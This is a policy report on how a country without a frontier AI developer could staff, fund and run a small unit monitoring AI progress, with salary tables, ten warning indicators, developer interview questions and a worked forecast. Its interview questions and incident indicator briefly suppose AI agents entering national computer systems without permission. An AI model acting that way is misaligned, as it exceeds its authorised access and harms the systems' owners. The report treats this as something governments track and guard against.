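The Institute wants Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and intended behaviour, but would keep disclosure of the first three categories voluntary. It argues that most leading developers already know the general technical facts, so publishing them would give little away, and that the public interest in company figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity. If so, the case for keeping disclosure voluntary is weaker than the Institute suggests, because these are the categories that would show whether the loop had started. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all.

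Two bills in Congress would go further than current law in covering models used only inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would make developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. That requirement comes closest to a direct warning that AI is speeding up its own development, though the word "materially" leaves developers a lot of room to decide that they have nothing to report yet.

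The Institute also wants the American testing centre to have at least $84 million a year, a direct line to a senior official and staff working inside the developers. Those staff could see which projects a company is running and which models it uses internally, without waiting for it to publish a figure.

Most of this would help only the US government. Clymer and colleagues likewise ask developers to tell their "home governments" about dangers that emerge from AI-accelerated research, which leaves out every country without a developer. For those countries, the Institute's voluntary public disclosures would be more useful than its confidential reports. The Institute also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated research, which could give a small unit a reason to ask its larger counterparts what they have seen.

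Clymer and colleagues suggest a test that any unit could now put to developers as a question. They say AI has automated most of a company's research and engineering once the company would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Managers can answer without revealing trade secrets. If a unit asks the same managers every six months, it may learn more from a change in their answers than from another figure for the percentage of code written by AI.

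## A unit of ten people: staff, sources, relations with developers and forecasts

A country without a frontier developer could run a useful monitoring unit with ten people and a little over £2 million a year. One of the ten would deal with developers full time. The others would test models, follow public sources, forecast and brief the government, and they could do most of this even if no developer cooperated.

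### How little most governments see

In a report for two research organisations, RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues examined how well European governments were following frontier AI in 2025. They divided the job into four tasks: tracking what models can do, studying the effects on society, assessing threats to national security, and comparing the country's position with that of its rivals. Britain was far ahead. A government source estimated that at least 300 people at AISI and in the science ministry worked on AI policy or on following AI's progress. AISI also had a team that tracked warning signs and briefed senior decision-makers in writing.

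The EU's AI Office had more legal power than AISI, but its starting budget of €46 million was less than half of AISI's. It also had no mandate in defence or national security, which the member states keep. France had joined several existing institutes into a consortium called INESIA, and critics worried about its unstable budget and rivalry among its members. Germany had AI specialists in its chancellery, five ministries and its information-security office, but no team responsible for combining their knowledge.

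Budgets and headcounts don't prove that a better-informed government makes better decisions. Negele and colleagues partly credit British expertise for the first AI summit, access to American models and a £31 billion technology agreement with the United States. But Britain is a large economy and home to Google DeepMind, so it might have got all three without that expertise. According to the report, Europe has the experts it needs to catch up, and the main obstacle is a lack of political will to bring them into government.

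The Dutch government tried a cheaper approach. Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues at Clingendael, a think tank in The Hague, wrote three scenarios for the Dutch intelligence service (AIVD) and the national authority for digital infrastructure, published as *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025). They interviewed experts, held a workshop in spring 2025, and sorted possible futures by whether the Netherlands can get the newest AI and how far AI spreads through daily life.

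In the first scenario, both companies and terrorists have access to open models. In the second, AI agents are everywhere and disrupt jobs and politics. In the third, Europe depends entirely on American or Chinese systems. After a power cut in 2029, a Dutchman called Sytse has to relearn how to plan a route without AI.

Such stories help officials think about consequences that no chart would show. But Gomes and colleagues consider forecasting AI both impossible and harmful, so an intelligence officer can't learn from their study which of the three futures is getting closer. They left out artificial general intelligence, and their experts were describing the AI of early 2025, a year before Mythos Preview. They recommend a permanent foresight office under the prime minister, with one or two officials from every other ministry and a yearly update on the country's readiness. A year is a long time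 between updates if time horizons double every four months, because they would grow eightfold.

A monitoring unit could use the scenarios by measuring their two uncertainties, access to AI and its spread. To measure access, it can track how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier and whether developers sell their best models in the country. To measure spread, it can survey firms to find out how many let AI agents act without approval. A shrinking lag would suggest the first scenario, while a lag of more than a year, with the best models reserved for American customers, would suggest the third.

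### Ten posts and what they cost

| Post | Salary | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Head | £145,000 | Sets priorities and briefs ministers |
| Cyber tester | £130,000 | Runs models against a copy of a typical national network |
| Two model testers | £105,000 each | Test open-weight and commercial models and measure the lag between them |
| Forecaster | £95,000 | Writes, updates and scores forecasts |
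| Developer relations officer | £95,000 | Interviews developers' staff and negotiates access |
| Compute and industry analyst | £80,000 | Follows data centres, chip sales and company accounts |
| Law and incidents officer | £75,000 | Reads what developers file abroad and receives incident reports |
| Government liaison officer | £75,000 | Works with ministries and the cyber-defence agency |
| Editor | £65,000 | Writes the monthly brief and publishes the reports |

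These salaries total £970,000 and are within the range AISI has advertised for most of its technical staff. Payroll taxes and pensions, assumed to add 30%, bring the wage bill to £1.26 million.

The running costs are rougher guesses. An eight-chip server at £2 per chip per hour costs £140,000 a year. Commercial models, secure offices and specialist contractors might cost £200,000 each, and travel, satellite images and bought forecasts another £130,000. The unit's total cost is £2.1 million, about 2% of the £100 million AISI started with.

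OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. At that rate, the unit's £200,000 allowance for commercial models would cover roughly a hundred days of one tester's work. The testers would therefore have to plan their runs carefully and do routine work with open-weight models on their own server.

Pay will be the hardest problem. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026) reports that most American federal salaries are capped at $195,200, and executive salaries at $250,600, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay. Doing this for the three testers alone would cost over $1.5 million a year, more than the ten salaries in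 the table combined, and few finance ministries would agree to that for a new unit.

A small government can offer interesting work instead. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, advises governments to put their best people in small teams with a wide remit, and warns against placing them in narrow jobs under managers who don't understand AI. He also suggests borrowing staff from organisations that keep paying most of their salary. A university or a non-profit might agree to that. Mahmood describes an American arrangement that lets experts work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would suit a few weeks of intensive testing, provided the private job isn't with a developer.

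None of the staff listed in the table knows much biology. A unit of this size can do its own work on cyber threats, but it would have to hire a contractor or rely on an ally for biological ones.

### Where to put it

A unit inside a ministry has a minister who is supposed to read its briefs, and it has a claim on other departments' information. But the minister can stop a report, as the American government did with one from its own testing centre. The unit would also have to follow civil-service pay and hiring rules unless it got exemptions like AISI's.

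An intelligence service could show the unit secret material and would hear of break-ins before most of the government, as Australia's signals agency did with the Medicare breach. But the unit could then publish very little, and a foreign company would wonder whether it was talking to spies. The unit would probably lose much of the access that depends on goodwill, a serious drawback for a country with no legal power over developers.

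An institute with its own founding law is the hardest to silence, but parliament may take a year or more to create it, and ministers can easily ignore a body outside their ministries. A government can save time by joining existing institutes together, as France did, but it then has to deal with several bosses and budgets.

A think tank could start within weeks, pay whatever salaries its donors accept and publish what it likes. However, no agency would have to send it incident reports, and it couldn't ask a hospital to search its logs. Its donors might have made their money in AI.

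In most countries, the best place for the unit is probably the prime minister's office or the ministry closest to it. The decree that founds the unit should fix its publication dates, and the liaison officer should spend two days a week at the cyber-defence agency. If the government isn't interested yet, a think tank is a good second choice, because officials can take over a working team later.

There is little evidence for any of these choices. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), written for the Dutch foreign ministry, compared the arrangements of Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore and found most of them too new to evaluate. It presents Singapore as a model of what a country can do with limited resources, because Singapore concentrates on a few niches. A small unit's natural niche is its own country, since nobody else will test models against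 the national language, hospitals, tax office and power grid.

### Borrowed tools and pooled tests

The unit shouldn't build anything it can get from someone else. AISI has developed testing software called Inspect, which other governments can use. Epoch AI and METR publish their data, and the unit can buy AI forecasts, rent its server and download free satellite images. It only has to produce its own hidden test questions.

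Governments can also share the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre founded it in November 2024. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and two months later published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. Kenya and Singapore are members, so a country doesn't need to host a frontier developer to join. An EU country is represented only through the EU unless it gets its own seat, as France has.

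This published work covers methods rather than secrets, but countries that test in the same way can divide the testing. Suppose five small countries with three testers each agree to cover the eight developers that matter. Each country studies one or two in depth and receives the results of all fifteen testers. Each also runs a short common test in its own language. They should agree beforehand that any member may publish its own results, so that one hesitant government can't delay the others.

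The network's two strongest members, the United States and Britain, may not be reliable partners. NIST describes the American centre's part in the network as a way to advance American interests and values. Heijmans and colleagues report that Britain has recently withdrawn from international efforts to reach consensus. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to work with a wider group that also includes Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. A very small country may find it easier to start with neighbours of its own size.

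### Ten indicators

The unit would follow ten indicators. The triggers in the last column are starting values, which it should adjust after its first year.

| Indicator | Source | Delay | Reliability | Reading that triggers a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | METR's chart | Weeks to months after release | Good for the trend, poor for one model | A result above the range the unit wrote down before the release |
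| General capability | Epoch Capabilities Index | Weeks | Good for comparing models | A score 5 points above the trend |
| Cyber ability | AISI's simulated break-ins | Weeks | Good, but based on few attempts | 5 more steps out of 32 than the previous best model |
| Lag of open-weight models | The unit's hidden tasks | Days | Good while the tasks stay secret | A lag of under four months on cyber tasks |
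| Each developer's computing power | Epoch's records, satellite images, rental deals | One to three months | Good for size, poor for who uses it | One developer's total doubles within six months |
| Spending and chip sales | Company accounts | Up to three months | Good for the industry, poor for one developer | Planned spending changes by a quarter |
| AI R&D automation | Developers' reports and interviews | Months | Weak for the level, better for changes | Managers would rather lose half their staff than their AI agents |
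| Findings from inside developers | Embedded evaluators | Months | Strong when critical | Evidence from a second developer that progress has sped up |
| Incidents | Developers, security agencies, the press | Days to months | Patchy | Any entry into a national system |
| Withheld models | Company announcements | Same day | Good for the fact, poor for the reason | A developer holds back a finished model because of what it can do |

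*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch AI's Lee, gives OpenAI's model a score of 166 on the Epoch index, the highest so far. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the best score should be about 173 in March 2027. The unit would set its warning trigger at 178, five points above that forecast, which is equal to a little over four months of progress.

The model with the highest overall score may not be the one to worry about. Lee also scores models separately on mathematics and software engineering, and on software Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. A unit mainly concerned with break-ins should watch the software score.

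Suppose each of the ten indicators has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any quarter, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 40% a quarter, and if the unit reported every alarm, ministers would soon stop reading. The chance of two or more false alarms in the same quarter is 9%, or about once in three years. The unit should therefore go to the minister when two indicators go off in the same quarter, and investigate when only one does. METR's horizons and Epoch's index should count as one indicator, because both rely on tasks with checkable answers and so tend to rise together. The unit should report an intrusion into a national system without waiting for a second indicator.

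### Dealing with developers

The unit needs two named contacts at each developer, one for policy and one for security, and a phone number that someone answers at night. In return, it should give each developer a single address for urgent notices. Twice a year it should send a practice notice to that address and time how long the right people in government take to read it, so that no warning sits in a mailbox as OpenAI's did in Australia.

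The developer relations officer's main work would be structured interviews, in which every person gets the same questions in the same words. Three people at each of eight developers, interviewed twice a year, make 48 interviews, or about one a week. They should include a research manager, someone from security and someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. The company has to approve the arrangement, so that nobody risks dismissal or prosecution by taking part. The questions could include these:

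- Is a model clearly more capable than your best public one now in internal use, and for roughly how long has it been?
- Do you monitor test agents while they run, and how long do you keep the logs?
- Has any of your agents entered a system in this country without permission?
- Would your team lose more by giving up its AI agents or half its staff?
- What is the chance that you will release a model above a given cyber score within six months?

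The interviewer records each answer as given, including "I can't say". If a research manager answers "no" in March and "I can't say" in September, the unit learns that something has changed, though it may be only the company's legal advice.

OpenAI has already answered a version of the fourth question by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. This is close to the point at which Clymer and colleagues would say that AI has automated most of the company's research. But the figures come from researchers, not managers, and people who enjoy a tool may exaggerate what they would give up for it. OpenAI also says that developers should have to report such measurements publicly, so a unit's request for them would be consistent with the company's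 own position.

Interviews can change an outsider's mind. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* describes how METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, using confidential research, staff interviews and test results from unreleased models. METR concluded that AI might account for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, though it called the figure uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. A small foreign unit would get much less access than METR did, and the company would choose whom the unit met. The unit's interviews would be useful mainly for noticing changes and deciding what to ask next.

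#### What a small country can offer

The unit can offer a company free tests in the national language and, in an emergency, find it the right official within an hour.

The government has more bargaining power with developers when it is buying from them. Its contracts for AI services could require the supplier to report within 72 hours any intrusion into a national system by any of its models, and to answer the unit's questions twice a year. This requires no new law. A developer might refuse these terms to a country that buys a few thousand licences, but several countries could use the same clause.

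Electricity and land may give a country even more bargaining power. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht considers the United Arab Emirates the only country of its kind that has bargained seriously over AI. It had money for chips and energy to run them, and used both to get the United States to change its export rules. A cool country with spare hydropower could ask any company that wants to build a data center there how large the site will be, who will use it and when it will open. The unit should supply these questions but leave the negotiations to others, or it will soon be under pressure not to say anything that could upset an investor.

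#### Secrets and conflicts of interest

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a model for confidentiality terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster.

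A government unit should insist on the same rights, and refuse any agreement that would stop it from warning its own ministers or the cyber-defence agency. It should also set an end date for each secret, perhaps a year after the model's release, and refuse to store anything that would help a thief copy a model. Before it promises secrecy, it has to check what the country's freedom-of-information law would force it to release.

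The rules on conflicts of interest have to be strict, because the unit will probably hire from a small circle of people who know one another. Nobody in the unit should own shares in a developer or accept its money, gifts or free use of its models. Staff should declare any friends and relatives who work for a developer. Two members of staff should attend every meeting with a developer, and the head and the developer relations officer should wait a year after leaving the unit before joining one. Such rules will deter some good candidates. Mahmood reports that experts hesitate to join the American government because they would have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The unit could give new staff six months to sell their shares and keep them off work involving those companies until they have done so.

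### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose that in June 2026, just after the expert panel LEAP has published its spring survey, the unit forecasts whether METR will publish an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for any model by 31 December 2027. The unit first writes down how it will settle the question. It will use METR's main chart, whatever tasks METR is using by then, and will withdraw the question if METR stops publishing horizons.

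The longest published time horizon in May was 3.1 hours, for Mythos Preview. Reaching eight hours takes log₂(8 ÷ 3.1), or 1.37, doublings. If horizons double every four months, a model will reach eight hours in late October 2026. On METR's slowest trend, a doubling every 196 days, that will happen around the start of February 2027, with eleven months to spare. Even if progress slowed to one doubling every 440 days, less than half the slowest measured pace, a model would still reach eight hours in time. The unit gives the trend a probability of 0.90 and assigns the remaining 0.10 to a sudden stall, a freeze on new models or a failure to measure them.

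LEAP did not collect forecasts of this exact probability, so the unit has to guess it from the dates. The superforecasters' median date for eight hours was 2028, which suggests slightly less than an even chance by the end of 2027, say 0.45. The experts' median was 2030, which suggests perhaps 0.25.

A common way to combine probability forecasts is to turn each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and take the geometric mean of the odds.

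| Source | Probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| Experts | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Superforecasters | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Combined | 0.57 | 1.35 |

The three odds multiply to 2.45, and the cube root of that is 1.35. As a probability, this is 1.35 ÷ 2.35, or 0.57. A plain average of the probabilities would give 0.53.

Nobody holds the view that the combined forecast of 0.57 expresses. Someone who trusts the trend thinks the event is nearly certain, and the median expert thinks it unlikely. The combined figure depends on which forecasts go into it. Without the experts it would be 0.73, and without the trend 0.34. A minister who sees only 0.57 will conclude that the event is about as likely as not, and won't see that two groups disagree strongly and one of them is probably wrong.

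The unit should therefore ask why the forecasts disagree before averaging them. Much of the disagreement here comes from timing, because LEAP's survey was nearly over when METR published the figure of 3.1 hours. At the pace the experts and superforecasters expected for 2026, that figure would reach eight hours in February 2027. Many of them would presumably raise their forecasts if asked again. The unit can ask a dozen specialists of its own and, until they reply, lean towards the trend with a forecast of about 0.8.

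The minister needs the number, the disagreement, the meaning and the decision that depends on it:

> We think there is about an 80% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI model will complete most test tasks that take a skilled programmer a full working day. Past trends point to early 2027. Outside experts expected it around 2030, but most answered before the latest result. The test tasks are tidy and have clear answers, and AI does worse on ordinary office work. If no model has passed five hours on this measure by March 2027, we will cut our estimate to about 50%. Because of this forecast, we advise you to bring forward the plan to replace old hospital systems by 2029.

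Even a short brief should keep the explanation of what the tasks are like. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review remarked that people often misread METR's original chart because its measures are complicated. The unit can now add the much shorter horizons that Naam gives for real work at OpenAI.

A unit that starts work in December 2026 needs a harder forecasting question than eight hours by the end of 2027. The new METR chart by Kinniment and colleagues may already have settled that one, and even if it hasn't, the answer would no longer distinguish between the main views of how fast AI is moving.

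A bar of 40 hours does separate the two trends. Reaching it from 3.1 hours in May 2026 takes 3.7 doublings. The four-month trend gets there at the end of July 2027 and the 196-day trend at the end of April 2028. The end of 2027 lies between these dates, so whether a model has reached 40 hours by then will help show which trend was right. The unit should recalculate both dates from the best model on the new chart, since a change of tasks can move every horizon at once.

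### The case against

Larger bodies already do much of this work. AISI tests models better than three people could, and METR and Epoch AI publish most of what a small unit would want to know about trends, so repeating their work would waste money. But AISI's briefs are for British decision-makers, and the American centre has shown how quickly a foreign source can stop providing information. None of these bodies will search another country's server logs or work out which of its hospitals are exposed. If AISI agreed to share its unpublished results, the unit could manage with one tester instead of three.

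Developers may well ignore a small state. Only two of the ten indicators, those on automated research and incidents, depend much on developers answering the unit, and both have other sources. If the interviews have produced nothing useful after two years, the unit can give the post to another tester. It will have spent about £250,000 on salary and other employment costs.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht says he thinks campaigners for AI safety waste their effort when they try to use middle powers, advanced economies with no strong position of their own in AI, to influence development in the United States and China. A developer that finds a European rule too annoying can ask the American government for help, and the United Nations has no power over a major state that disagrees. A country that tries anyway uses up influence it needs for its own interests.

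Leicht would rather see these campaigners help middle powers cope with AI once it arrives. He expects criminals to target rich populations whose governments are slow to prepare. He also worries about jobs, because the United States can tax its AI companies to support people who lose theirs, while other countries will find that much harder.

Leicht is probably right about influence, but a monitoring unit exists to tell the government how long it has to prepare, not to steer developers. Each of Leicht's own priorities depends on that information. A health ministry, for example, has to know whether it has eight months or three years to secure its networks. Leicht himself has complained that middle powers underestimate the pace of AI. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for imports of AI chips, those in the lower tiers faced limits that could have ruined their plans,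 but their leaders hardly reacted. An analyst assigned to follow chips would have noticed the limits the day they were announced.

His objection is still reasonable where skilled people are scarce. A country with only ten people who could do this work may need most of them to secure its hospitals and power grid. It should begin with four staff: the head, the cyber tester, the forecaster and the liaison officer. Their salaries total £445,000.

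The unit is most likely to fail by giving good warnings that nobody acts on. Leicht warns that governments can announce an AI strategy unit and still avoid every difficult decision. Mahmood believes that a small office could have predicted America's shortage of electricity for AI years ahead, just by extending the trend in computing power. He may be right, but someone would still have had to build the power lines. In Australia, a general warning about old systems did not lead anyone to close the Medicare portal.

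Each indicator should therefore have an owner outside the unit and an action agreed in advance. For example, if open-weight models come within four months of the frontier on cyber tasks, the health ministry would have 60 days to disconnect or repair its exposed systems, or tell the minister why it can't. Ministers should answer every warning in writing within two weeks, even if they decide to do nothing. After three years, an outside reviewer should ask which decisions the unit changed. If nobody can name one, the government should close the unit and spend the £2.1 million on defences.
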